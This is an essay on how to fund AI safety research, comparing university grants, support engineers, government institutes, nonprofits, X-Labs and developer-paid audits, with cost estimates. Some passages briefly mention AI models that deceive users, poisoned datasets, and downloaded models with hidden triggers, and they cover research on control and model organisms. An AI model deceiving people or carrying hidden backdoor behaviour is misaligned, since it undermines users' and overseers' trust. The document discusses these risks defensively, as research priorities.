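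Suppose five approaches to a safety problem each have a 10% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, that chance is still 10%.

Arrow similarly recommended starting with a wide variety of projects and dropping the weaker ones as results came in, because early in a line of research there is little evidence to separate good projects from bad ones. This works only if results pass freely between projects, which is another reason to publish them.

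The case for giving the money to universities also depends on the factual claims that companies are concentrating on approaches that suit their own products and that university researchers are likely to choose different ones.

On the first, the best evidence is the 2024 review by Delaney and colleagues, who sorted the companies' 80 papers into 11 topics. Four topics accounted for 69 of the papers: human feedback, interpretability, robustness and safety evaluations. The review identified three topics with few or no papers where companies also had little incentive to do more:

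- **Model organisms (one paper).** A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation. If one of its products later caused harm, a court might be more likely to find it negligent, since it had known about the danger.
- **Safety by design (two papers).** This means finding new ways to build AI that are safer from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs. Any benefit is probably years away, and the result might be less capable than today's systems.
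- **Multi-agent safety (no papers).** Several AI systems can cause harm together that none of their makers intended. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading programs helped to wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market for a short time. It is hard to know which company to blame for an accident like that, so each has less reason to prevent it.

The counts miss some work. Delaney and colleagues searched company websites. They also searched a preprint server for papers with a first author from a company and certain words in the title. This method excluded Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for how AI systems cooperate. Companies may also keep some research secret, for example to avoid helping attackers.

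The review is now two years old and partly out of date, so a funder who wants to fill gaps today needs a new count. It found no company papers on control (keeping even a misbehaving model within limits), but predicted that companies would take up the topic if outsiders showed promising results. Control is now one of the three fields of AI Forge, and frontier companies helped DARPA choose its challenges. Public money has also reached two of the three neglected topics. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a form of safety by design, and the Tübingen team is training model organisms.

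Supporters disagree about what the gaps in companies' research are. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says companies largely neglect robustness against attack and interpretability research on small models. Delaney and colleagues found that robustness and interpretability were among the topics companies published on most, though they didn't separate work on small models from the rest.

Evidence on what university researchers would choose is mixed. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, about 71% of them academics, about research with human subjects. Such research might test whether people who use a chatbot every day become emotionally dependent on it. The researchers agreed that such studies are valuable and said the main obstacles were a lack of time, funding and participants, all of which grants could help with.

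But the technical researchers in the survey tended to value human studies less than their colleagues did, and to collaborate less with other disciplines. Some respondents also described tension with their mentors or institutions over this kind of research. University research follows its own fashions, so a grant scheme that leaves every choice to computer scientists may produce less variety than its supporters hope. The survey is only a rough guide, since Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference.

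Companies may also ignore some ideas because they are bad. Five independent approaches with a 1% chance of success each have only about a 5% chance of producing at least one success, which is worse than one approach with a 10% chance. Delaney and colleagues deliberately didn't judge how promising each topic was, but they noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a leading supporter of mathematical theories of how agents reason, had moved away from that work because it no longer expected significant results in time.

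### Training the people regulators and auditors hire

Bengio and colleagues say the national institutions that oversee AI will need far more talent than almost any current policy would give them. People learn research mostly by doing it for several years under supervision. A company that trains a beginner may lose them to a rival, so it has a reason to hire people who already have experience. Universities train beginners as part of their normal work, so a research grant to a university pays for trained people as well as papers.

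This is the strongest reason to choose universities over other independent organisations. Arrow called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident". The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says that companies fund established researchers but don't focus on educating newcomers. It also says that some people it funded went on to work with or for the major companies.

According to Klyman and colleagues, new AI PhDs in 2011 were equally likely to choose academia or industry, but by 2020 nearly 70% went into industry. They put average pay at $113,000 for an American computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta.

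If publicly funded training is meant to produce more safety research, a graduate who joins Anthropic's safety team may still do very useful work there. But if it is meant to build expertise independent of AI companies, the public has paid to train someone for a company it wanted to check. A graduate who goes on to make models more powerful doesn't help with either aim.

These figures cover all AI PhDs, and students who choose safety may want different jobs. The figures also stop three years before Britain set up the first government AI safety institute, and many of the public jobs such students might now want didn't exist then. A better study would follow students on safety grants into their later jobs and compare them with similar students who had no grant.

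### How much to spend

Economic theory doesn't provide a figure for how much to spend on research. Arrow's rule was to fund research until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere, but he admitted that nobody could calculate this reliably in advance. He thought the best anyone could do was estimate future returns from past ones. AI safety is too young to have much of a record, so the published targets are judgements.

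In the best-known proposal, Bengio and colleagues call for major technology companies and public funders to spend one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They describe this as comparable to what is spent on making AI more capable, but they don't show a calculation. They suggest that governments supplement ordinary grants with prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

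Bengio and colleagues also point to the small share of AI publications that are about safety, but the number of papers is a poor measure of spending. According to Klyman and colleagues, Google spent almost $200 million on computing for a single model, Gemini Ultra.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, and that AI safety gets much less. The comparison gives a useful sense of scale, but a government can't use it to work out how much good research lacks funding.

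Other targets are shares of computing power. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024, it disbanded the team responsible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for companies to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for transparent safety research.

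Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models where that computing power should come from. In his starting case, a company uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. He assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Moving computing power from customers to safety, with most of the shift early on, cuts the chance to 51%. These figures depend on assumptions about the risk, as Gan makes clear, so they can't justify a particular target. More usefully, he finds that if a company already spends most of its computing power on research, slowing its work on more capable models may hurt customers less than taking computing power from them.

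Any share target also needs a rule for what counts as safety research. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can make models more capable, and human feedback is a clear case. A company could relabel a lot of ordinary product development as safety and get much closer to a target of one third without changing what it does.

None of these targets reserves anything for universities. A company could meet the one-third target entirely with its own staff, and a government could meet it through national laboratories.

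## The case for paying support staff

A government that gives universities more project grants will mostly get more students and postdocs. Advocates of paying for support staff think this leaves university AI safety groups with many ideas and too few people who can build the software to test them.

### Why university groups lack engineers

PhD students are much cheaper than senior engineers. In the 2025–26 academic year, a British PhD student cost at least £20,780 for the stipend and £5,006 for home fees, according to the University of Reading's *Pricing policy*. A senior engineer costs about £73,000 a year with pension and payroll taxes, as calculated in the worked example below, so a professor can take on almost three students for the same money. The students also earn degrees, which universities exist partly to provide.

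Without support staff, students write the software. Suppose one of them builds a program that runs 500 safety tests on any new model. She knows which tests break when a company changes how its model connects to other software, and why the scoring has an odd exception. When she graduates, the next student has to spend months working this out or start again. The first student could have written a proper manual, but she needed papers to get her next job, and academic hiring and promotion committees give little credit for manuals.

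Universities also struggle to compete for people who are good at this work. The University of Dundee's *Senior Research Software Engineer* (2026) advertised a salary of £46,735 to £55,755. The same year, the AI Security Institute offered research engineers £85,000 to £95,000, and frontier companies can pay more.

Most projects don't need an engineer full-time. A group might need one for two months to set up its experiments and then for a day a week, and few good engineers would take a job on those terms. Five neighbouring groups could together keep one engineer busy, but they apply to different funders at different times, so nobody creates the post.

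The most direct evidence of a shortage of support staff in AI safety comes from the Fund for Alignment Research, a nonprofit led by four young researchers. They started it after noticing that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but "lacked the institutional framework and hiring pipeline". In 2022 they offered "a technical team as a service", in which the fund would recruit, train and manage engineers and lend them to researchers, at first for free. The fund was testing this with professors' laboratories at Cambridge and Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $425,800 so that Ethan Perez, one of the leaders, could hire four engineers, at about $106,000 each including equipment.

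The organisation, now called FAR.AI, obtained more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Funders clearly valued its work, but they were also paying for its own research and field-building, so the sum doesn't measure demand for engineers.

The founders did not say how many groups lacked engineers. Some people who hire for AI safety organisations think experienced supervisors are scarcer than engineers. If they're right, an extra engineer will help less in a group whose professor is already too busy to plan the next experiment. But a senior engineer can take over some of the supervision, especially when students need help with code.

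### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

Thompson and Chapin's memo, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, proposed one research software engineer for every three graduate students. They argue that scientists who finish their training and want to keep doing experiments themselves can either become professors, who spend much of their time managing people and applying for grants, or take staff posts with lower pay and status. Many leave universities instead, and the public loses part of what it paid to train them.

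Students do most of the hands-on work in university laboratories. Thompson and Chapin argue that experienced researchers are far more productive because they know how to get things done in their field and can stop a team from repeating old mistakes. Companies, national laboratories and a few rich university laboratories already give such researchers long careers. Their research is often similar to that of other university laboratories, which is a good reason to blame the reliance on students on the way governments fund universities.

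Thompson and Chapin's main example is deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. They say progress was slow until easy-to-use software tools arrived in the mid-2010s. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because faster chips and larger datasets arrived at around the same time and, as Thompson and Chapin acknowledge, the tools came mostly from private investment. The example shows that good software matters, but a government could reasonably conclude that companies will write it. Companies are less likely to write software that finds faults in their own products.

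They recommend four steps:

- The National Science Foundation (NSF) would hold a workshop for funders, national laboratories and companies that employ career scientists, and publish a plan.
- The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, would set up a working group on hiring technicians, statisticians and programmers.
- NSF's computing directorate would invite professors who don't yet have tenure, in many fields, to apply for an engineer. Applicants would have to explain how the engineer would advance their research and maintain open-source software that others depend on.
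- One or both agencies would pay salaries and equipment for "co-founded" laboratories, each run by a professor and a career scientist, for five to seven years.

A few co-founded laboratories already exist, including the AbuGoot Lab at MIT and the Carpenter-Singh Lab at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. Thompson and Chapin borrow the idea partly from technology start-ups, where one founder often manages the company while the other builds the product. They don't compare the results of co-founded laboratories with those of ordinary ones, so people may have heard only of the ones that succeeded.

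Thompson and Chapin say the reform doesn't need massive funding, but they give no budget. The workshop and the working group would be cheap, but the staffing ratio would not. In the invented American budget in the first section, three students cost $180,000 a year and an engineer cost $150,000, so adding the engineer would raise the staff bill by 83%. If its budget stayed the same, the laboratory would have to give up about 45% of its students to reach the ratio. That is a serious loss if training people is a main reason for funding universities.

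### Four ways to employ an engineer

The simplest way to fund support staff is to include their salaries in a project grant. The university employs the engineer, the professor who won the grant directs the work, and the job ends when the grant runs out unless another replaces it. Dundee's engineer has a 24-month contract on a €14 million European project that is developing AI tools for high blood pressure. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Senior Research Software Engineer* (2026) advertised a post in London, mainly working on software for analysing brain recordings, until September 2028. Any extension depends on further grants.

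University AI safety groups hire in much the same way. The University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) offered £35,681 to £39,424 for a post, funded by Coefficient Giving, that ends in October 2027 unless the university finds more money. A salary line directs money to a need that reviewers have already judged worthwhile, but this design has also produced the shortage.

A named award would go to the engineer instead of the professor. The university would still be the legal employer, but the engineer would propose the work and could move to another project when one finished, until the award expired. Thompson and Chapin's co-founded laboratories are similar, except that the scientist would share the award with a professor. An award in the engineer's own name would bring some of the status that staff posts lack. The funder would need a fair way to compare applicants whose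 best work is software that other people used to write papers.

A third option is a central pool of engineers whom the university employs on lasting contracts and hires out to projects. When one project ends, the engineer starts another. University College London (UCL) has such a pool in its Centre for Advanced Research Computing. It has advertised permanent posts at £43,981 to £52,586 (*Research Software Engineer*, 2026) and £54,172 to £63,752 (*Senior Research Software Engineer*, 2025). According to an earlier UCL advertisement, a senior engineer in the pool designs, repairs and maintains scientific software in all subject areas.

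The pool takes on the risk that an engineer will have no paying work. Suppose an engineer costs £72,744 a year and has 220 working days, and the pool expects to charge 80% of those days to projects. It has to charge about £413 a day to break even. If projects book only 60% of the days, the pool loses about £18,000 on that engineer in a year. A pool also creates paperwork, because the rules in UK Research and Innovation (UKRI)'s *Funding assurance programme* require universities to charge the hours staff actually worked on each project, not the hours budgeted. UKRI has found several cases in which universities didn't keep adequate records.

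The last design is a shared facility whose own staff serve many universities. Trusted CI, an American cybersecurity centre for science with a team from several institutions, has worked this way since 2012. According to Berkeley Lab, one of those institutions, it helps the operators of research computing systems run cybersecurity programmes and checks the security of scientific software. The end of one client's project has little effect on the staff, but the facility's own funding can run out. Berkeley Lab's *Trusted CI, the National Science Foundation Cybersecurity of Excellence* lists three NSF awards behind the centre. If a funder doesn't renew such an award, every university that relies on the facility loses its help at once.

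For AI safety, a shared facility probably makes more sense than a pool at most universities. Safety groups are small, and a single university may not have enough of them to keep even two specialist engineers busy. A facility could maintain the test software that groups across the country use. A large university with a general pool could still assign some of its engineers to safety projects, and work for other clients would keep them employed when safety grants were scarce.

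### The AI assurance engineer at Illinois

A public grant is creating a support role of this kind at the University of Illinois. *NSF backs new effort to secure scientific AI* (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, 2026) reports that NSF is paying $896,000 over three years for VERITAS, a project led by Anita Nikolich, a research scientist at the university. The project will try out a new job, "AI Assurance Engineer", at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which runs large computers for researchers.

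Scientists increasingly depend on AI models and datasets they didn't make. Someone could tamper with a dataset so that it still looks normal but leads a model to wrong results. A model from a public website could work properly until a particular input triggers hidden behaviour. Antivirus software is unlikely to detect either problem, because neither requires ordinary malicious code.

The engineer will review selected AI projects before researchers start using them. This includes scanning model files for unsafe or malicious behaviour, looking for weaknesses in the surrounding software and assessing what could go wrong with autonomous agents. For example, an agent might have permission to change data or operate laboratory equipment when it only needs to read files.

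The post combines two of the designs above. The engineer will work at a shared facility and help many projects, but the money comes from one fixed-term grant, which also pays for standard descriptions of models and datasets and for exercises in which students learn to find tampered data. If the engineer cost $150,000 a year plus 50% overhead, as in the invented budget, the post would cost $675,000 over three years, or three-quarters of the grant. The actual salary could be quite different. The university's announcement includes no plan for the post after the three years.

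VERITAS is only partly AI safety research. The NSF programme that funds it aims to protect the computing systems and data that scientists use, and the engineer will mostly check other people's AI projects. The pilot is still a useful precedent, because NSF agreed to pay for a new kind of support job whose main output is not papers. It will be more informative if the university records how many problems the engineer finds that the scientists would have missed.

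### What a senior engineer costs

British universities publish their pay scales, so a funder can estimate the cost of a post fairly closely. The University of Exeter (2026) lists a salary of £56,535, which is a reasonable figure for a senior engineer. It is slightly above the top of Dundee's range, inside UCL's, and within the £50,067 to £59,396 that the Oxford Martin School (2026) is offering a senior researcher on the technical side of AI verification.

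On top of a salary at this level, Exeter pays £8,197 for the pension, £7,730 for National Insurance (a payroll tax) and £282 for a tax that funds apprenticeships. Including salary, the total is £72,744 a year, or £363,720 over five years. By the same method, a postdoc on £43,482 costs £55,775 a year, or £278,875 over five years. That salary is near the middle of the range for a post on the safety of AI agents in the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Machine Learning* (2026).

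British universities used to charge overhead as a percentage of staff costs, but they now charge a fixed sum for each full-time post, as the University of Strathclyde's *Estates & indirect rates* explains. Across British universities, the middle half of rates for 2025–26 runs from £57,503 to £68,839 for indirect costs and from £7,328 to £11,707 for non-laboratory space, according to UKRI. Together they add about £65,000 to £81,000 a year, which roughly doubles the cost of the engineer.

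For comparison, the AI Security Institute expected to hire research engineers and research scientists at Level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000 (*Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, 2026). This is made up of a base salary of £47,355 and a technical allowance of £37,645 to £47,645 (*Expression of Interest*). The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary. With the same payroll taxes as at Exeter, an engineer on £90,000 costs the institute about £117,000 a year.

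The table gives the cost of each post over five years and the number of posts that £27 million, the size of the Alignment Project, would fund. The last row gives the figures if a university matched the institute's pay and added its own overhead.

| Post | Salary | Five years, pay and on-costs | Five years with overhead | Posts for £27 million, with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | £43,482 | £279,000 | £603,000–£682,000 | 39–44 |
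| Senior engineer | £56,535 | £364,000 | £688,000–£766,000 | 35–39 |
| Engineer on the AI Security Institute's pay | £90,000 | £585,000 | £909,000–£987,000 | 27–29 |

The real costs will be somewhat higher, because these figures leave out pay rises, recruitment, travel and computing, and most of Exeter's salaries date from August 2025. But some universities charge overhead only on posts they classify as research. If a university classified the engineer as technical staff and charged no overhead, £27 million would pay for 74 such engineers.

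The engineer's pay and on-costs are 30% higher than the postdoc's, but the engineer costs only 12% to 14% more once overhead is included, because overhead in Britain is a fixed charge per person. This makes experienced staff relatively good value. In the American system, where overhead is a percentage, the engineer would still cost 30% more.

The Alignment Project's entire £27 million would pay for about two engineers for every three of its 60 projects over five years, with nothing left for the research itself. An average grant of £450,000 can cover an engineer for two years, but with overhead this takes £275,000 to £307,000, or around two-thirds of the money. If a funder paid only 80% of the full cost, which Research Councils UK gave as the rate for most types of spending, £27 million would fund between 44 and 49 posts for five years. The universities would have to pay the remaining 20%,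 which over five years equals the full cost of every post for one year.

Matching the institute's pay would make each engineer about 30% more expensive. That could be worth it if better pay attracted much stronger applicants or kept people long enough to avoid training a replacement every two years. Universities could also copy the institute's pay structure. Its base salary is within the normal university range, and an allowance makes up the difference without changing anyone else's pay scale or pension.

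### Lasting salaries and changing research

A funder can stop making grants fairly easily, but ending a permanent job is slow and unpleasant. AI safety changes faster than most fields, as the recent rise of research on control shows. A university might hire an engineer this year to maintain one kind of safety test that researchers have little use for in five years. AI agents also already write a great deal of code, and they may replace some of research engineers' work.

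This is a strong objection to a permanent post for one project or one professor. It is weaker against a pool, because an engineer who can run large models, organise data and build reliable tests can move from one topic to another, and UCL makes such moves part of the job. But if safety groups started doing most of their research with human volunteers, a specialist in large computer clusters would need retraining or a different employer.

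The Fund for Alignment Research tried the opposite approach in 2022. It offered engineers renewable contracts of six to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 for a full-time year. If researchers asked for more help than it had, it planned to choose the projects it thought most promising. Short contracts at good pay are a sensible way to test a new idea quickly, but a poor way to maintain software that other people will still need in four years.

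A funder can also limit its commitment without making the jobs short-term. Setting aside six months' pay and on-costs for each engineer, to cover gaps between projects, would reduce the posts £27 million buys from 35–39 to 33–37. Guaranteeing the salaries permanently would cost far more. If the funder invested the £27 million and spent 4% of it each year, it could support only seven engineers with full overhead. A five- to seven-year grant to a pool is a better compromise, provided the funder decides on renewal at least a year before the money runs out, so that engineers don't start looking for other jobs while they wait.

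## The case for spending the money elsewhere

The £27 million that would keep 35 to 39 senior engineers in British universities for five years could instead pay about 46 engineers at the AI Security Institute, even though its salaries are much higher. The comparison is a little unfair because only the university figure includes overhead, and the institute also has to pay for offices and computers. People who agree that AI safety research needs more money can still disagree about whether it should go to universities, government institutes, nonprofits, new kinds of independent research team or the AI companies themselves. Some people would rather make developers pay for outside scrutiny than have taxpayers fund it.

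### Government institutes

A university group that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can publish a paper, but officials may not read it. Staff at the AI Security Institute already work inside the government. According to its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute exists because responsible action on AI "requires technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government".

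The institute can get a prime minister's attention in a way that few professors can expect to. In November 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

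The institute can also pay enough to compete for people who might otherwise join a frontier company. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, almost half the salary is a technical allowance, and the post is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. That month the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was advertising a fixed-term post in cyber defence at £45,505 to £51,241. Recruits to the red team also work on several companies' models before release.

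Before the autumn budget, even techUK, the technology industry's trade association, asked the government to give the institute more money, calling it "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence".

The US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, had a harder time. Congress never authorised or funded it, so the Commerce Department paid for a very small staff from what Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, called "couch change". Reich, a political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, thought one of his main qualifications was that Stanford was paying his salary.

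Its access to unreleased models was voluntary too. Reich thought companies agreed because outside tests let them claim that they weren't judging their own models, which might also protect them if something went wrong. The staff had to keep explaining that they tested for a few specific dangers and did not certify models as safe. In Britain, Burnham has offered companies the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can presumably decline. A government institute may be much better than a university at getting access, but so far it still needs companies to agree.

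The other weakness is that ministers control what the public learns. Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter, but another prime minister might have kept it private. The reported order to CAISI to stop publishing suggests the risk is real.

High pay doesn't guarantee that people stay, either. The AI Security Institute's recruitment page carries endorsements from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it lists as former chief scientist and former research director.

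### Nonprofit laboratories

FAR.AI, the Berkeley nonprofit that began by lending engineers to other people's projects, now has more than 40 staff. It claims to do technical research at a scale academia can't match, while keeping the freedom of a nonprofit. It tries many ideas cheaply, scales up the few that look promising, and then builds prototypes to persuade companies and governments to adopt them.

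This arrangement avoids several of the staffing problems universities have. FAR.AI advertises research engineering posts at $100,000 to $190,000 a year. Engineers share authorship of papers with scientists, can propose their own research and work in small groups that stay together when a project ends. Applicants take a programming test of just over an hour, have two interviews and usually do a paid trial of up to a week. Staff do not have to teach undergraduates or win tenure.

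The case for spending the money elsewhere is strong for a funder who wants a particular experiment done well within a year. FAR.AI is larger than almost any single professor's group, although universities together publish far more safety research than nonprofits.

The main worry about laboratories like FAR.AI is who funds them. At a FAR.AI event, Reich asked whether his hosts had money from Open Philanthropy and guessed that they did, saying this was "a good bet" for organisations of this kind in the area. A laboratory that can refuse OpenAI may still find it difficult to refuse its largest donor, and if that donor's priorities change, many similar laboratories could lose money at once. FAR.AI also tests some companies' models before release, for which it needs their permission.

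Government grants would make nonprofits less dependent on a few donors. But the funding would again be fixed-term, and nonprofits rarely have tuition income to fall back on when a grant ends. Universities still have an advantage in training beginners, since FAR.AI mentors its engineers but awards no doctorates. A government can let both universities and nonprofits apply, as the Alignment Project did.

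### Dedicated teams on milestone contracts

Some critics of university research think the main problem is the project grant. Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, proposed that the American government fund 25 independent "X-Labs" at $10 million to $50 million a year each for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. The labs would do "team-based, exploratory, and infrastructure-heavy work" in AI for science. The plan would cost $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion in total.

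The National Science Foundation adopted the name and much of the idea in May 2026, when it announced $1.5 billion over a decade for what it called research "outside of traditional institutions" (NSF left room in the first round for only two topics). A team passes through up to three phases:

1. Phase 0 lasts nine to 12 months and pays up to $1.5 million. The team plans its research, its legal structure and its handling of data and intellectual property. It also submits a small, a medium and a large budget for the next phase, so that officials can see what extra money would buy.
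2. Phase 1 lasts 24 to 36 months and pays up to $50 million a year. The leaders must work on it full-time. A team that finishes early can move on early.
3. Phase 2 has no fixed length. By the end of it, the foundation hopes, a team will have found other support or finished its mission.

Officials hold a "go/no-go" review before Phase 1 and again before Phase 2, and drop the weaker teams. Within each phase, NSF pays an invoice only after the team has reached and documented the agreed milestone.

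In return, the team gets unusual freedom. By Phase 1 it must be able to hire people, set their salaries, spend money and change its technical approach without a parent institution's approval. The foundation expects these decisions to take days rather than weeks. A university can host a team during Phase 0, but the team must then become independent of it in practice. An engineer in an X-Lab could therefore earn a market salary and work with the same colleagues for several years, which is much of what advocates of support staff want.

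If each Phase 1 team received $50 million a year for three years, the $1.5 billion would fund only ten teams. At $10 million a year, the low end that R&D World reports, it would fund 50. Either way, nothing would be left for the other phases. The foundation hasn't said how many teams it will choose.

There is also no sign yet of an X-Lab for AI safety. The topics NSF added in September were AI for physical systems, the functions of biological sequences, and computing at the limits of physics. For the first, NSF wants new robotics, sensing and control technology and will reject proposals that merely connect a language model to an off-the-shelf robot, according to ExecutiveGov.

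The general rules would also cause problems. They exclude projects whose main purpose is to build a testbed, and technologies that already attract a lot of private investment. A shared facility for testing frontier models might be excluded for both reasons. A government could write different rules for a safety programme, but payment by milestone would still be awkward for some research. Suppose a team promises a working lie detector for AI models by month 18 and discovers in month 12 that the method can't work. Everyone in the field would benefit from knowing this, but the team would miss its milestone. The foundation lets teams renegotiate milestones, so a sensible programme officer could solve this.

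The teams also own their intellectual property. NSF asks for plans to share data and make the technology widely accessible, but it also wants those plans to encourage commercialisation. A team that hoped to sell a safety test would have a reason to keep its questions secret.

### The companies themselves

The best argument for leaving most safety research to companies is that they can study and fix a model while they are training it. If a model starts to deceive its users halfway through training, an engineer at the company can look at the problem the same afternoon, change the training and see whether the change helps. An outside group usually gets the model months later, and if it finds a solution, it still has to persuade the company to use it. OpenAI made a version of this argument even while giving money to outsiders.

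Anthropic, with 119 full-time safety staff on Glass.ai's estimate, is a good example of what a company can assemble. Companies' resources can be large enough to change public programmes too. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting Britain's new £100 million biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. (Credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value.)

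Governments already buy some security research from businesses. The same British package includes £60 million for a scheme that pays companies to develop new products for healthcare and for AI security and assurance. It also includes a £25 million challenge fund for firms working on AI and cybersecurity. But techUK says the £60 million scheme is meant to help smaller firms, not frontier developers.

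Paying a frontier developer to study the safety of its own models would be harder to defend. If the company had planned to spend $20 million on this work and a government paid for it instead, the company could move that money to product development. The public would have paid for research that was going to happen anyway. The company would probably still decide what to publish, and could close the team later, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team in 2024. People who trust companies to do the research therefore have a better case for requiring them to fund it than for subsidizing it.

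### Audits that developers pay for

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The main duties in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028 each must pay for an audit every year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

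That requirement should create jobs for people with the skills that independent research needs. If eight developers each paid for a team of five, the law would support 40 auditors without a single public grant, and it would go on doing so each year unless legislators changed it. Demand may also grow. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. (There will be fewer developers than models.)

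An auditor also has a right to see the developer's materials, which no research grant provides. The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm.

Audits have support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, and two members of Congress, one from each party, have published a draft bill that would have the federal government license auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises companies on audits, sees a wider shift from asking companies to describe their safety procedures to checking that the procedures work. It cites the audits that EU law already requires of very large online platforms.

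But an audit serves a different purpose from research. It checks whether the developer complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Each developer writes its own framework, though the Act lists what it must contain. An auditor could correctly report that a company ran every test in its framework even if the tests were poor. Cooley expects auditors to also examine whether the company's precautions are effective, but they can only do that once someone has developed good methods for it.

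The public may not learn much from the reports either. A developer can redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and DLA Piper found no provision that gives the state an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The developer also picks and pays the auditor, although the Act has rules on conflicts of interest.

The penalties are also small. A first violation costs up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. If an audit cost more than $1 million, a company could save money by skipping the first one and paying the fine, though doing so would attract a lot of bad publicity. Developers may also hope the law won't last, since the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI.

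Audits and university research could support each other. Universities could train auditors and develop tests for them to use, and a legislature could make developers pay for this work too. The Illinois Act already lets a state agency charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of administering the law.

### Slow, cautious or captured grants

Some objections to public funding are about how governments choose what to fund, whoever receives the money.

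The first complaint is that grants take too long to win. A post on the LessWrong forum, where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, cites a survey in which Australian researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal. In an American survey of astronomers and psychologists, a proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and their colleagues another 55, or about a month of full-time work in total. European Union grants can require partners in several countries, and decisions sometimes take a year. Some philanthropists who fund AI safety accept two-page proposals and answer within a few months.

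Funders can save applicants much of this time. If all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project had spent 34 days on a proposal, they would have used about 124 working years. If they had first filled in a short form that took, say, three days, and only the 101 shortlisted teams had written a full proposal, the total would have been about 27 years. The wait between application and funding is harder to shorten, even for programmes that promise speed. The first X-Labs teams are due to begin Phase 0 in December 2026 and spend at least nine months on it, so none will have full funding until about 16 months after the launch.

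Critics also say that expert panels favour safe projects. If five reviewers score proposals out of five, a predictable project might get a 4 from everyone, while a strange one gets three 5s, a 2 and a 1, and averages 3.6. A panel that can only fund projects averaging at least 3.8 would then reject the one that most of its members liked best. The Alignment Project's first stage had a similar risk, because a proposal had to pass on feasibility as well as innovation, and really new ideas often look infeasible. A funder can reduce the problem by letting each reviewer pick one proposal a year to fund despite a low average. That will produce more failures, which officials may find hard to explain to a parliament.

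The LessWrong post mainly warns that organisations already good at getting government money will take most of the new funding for AI safety. It predicts that governments will soon spend much more on AI safety because voters care about it, and that officials won't know what to fund. These organisations will learn to sound like experts and win money for work such as teaching people about the misuse of AI or testing models for bias. The first awards will then shape what officials see as a normal project, so better proposals will look odd to them later.

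The prediction is plausible, and the American record partly supports it, since the first awards from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems paid for little work on frontier models. But the programme's reviewers chose technical projects with clear definitions of safety, which is not the outcome the post warns of. The post's list of unhelpful projects is also a matter of opinion. Someone who loses a job because of biased hiring software has been harmed, and many researchers count preventing such harm as safety work.

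Connections matter in AI safety too. LawZero won an Alignment Project award while its founder sat on the project's advisory board, and many nonprofits share the same few donors. The best protection is probably to recruit reviewers who know the technical work, exclude those with an interest in the result and publish the reasons for each award. The post's author wants AI safety researchers to apply early and often, so that officials see good proposals first, and is organising a group to help them. The post doesn't ask governments to withhold funding.

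### The facts in dispute

These disagreements depend partly on values, such as how much anyone should trust a government or a company. But six of them turn on questions of fact:

- Do public grants lead to safety research that nobody would otherwise have done? If they mostly replace private money or raise engineers' wages, audits that developers pay for look like a better deal.
- Does an engineer or staff scientist add more to a university group than the students the same salary could support? The case for support staff fails if the answer is no, even if the case for research grants succeeds.
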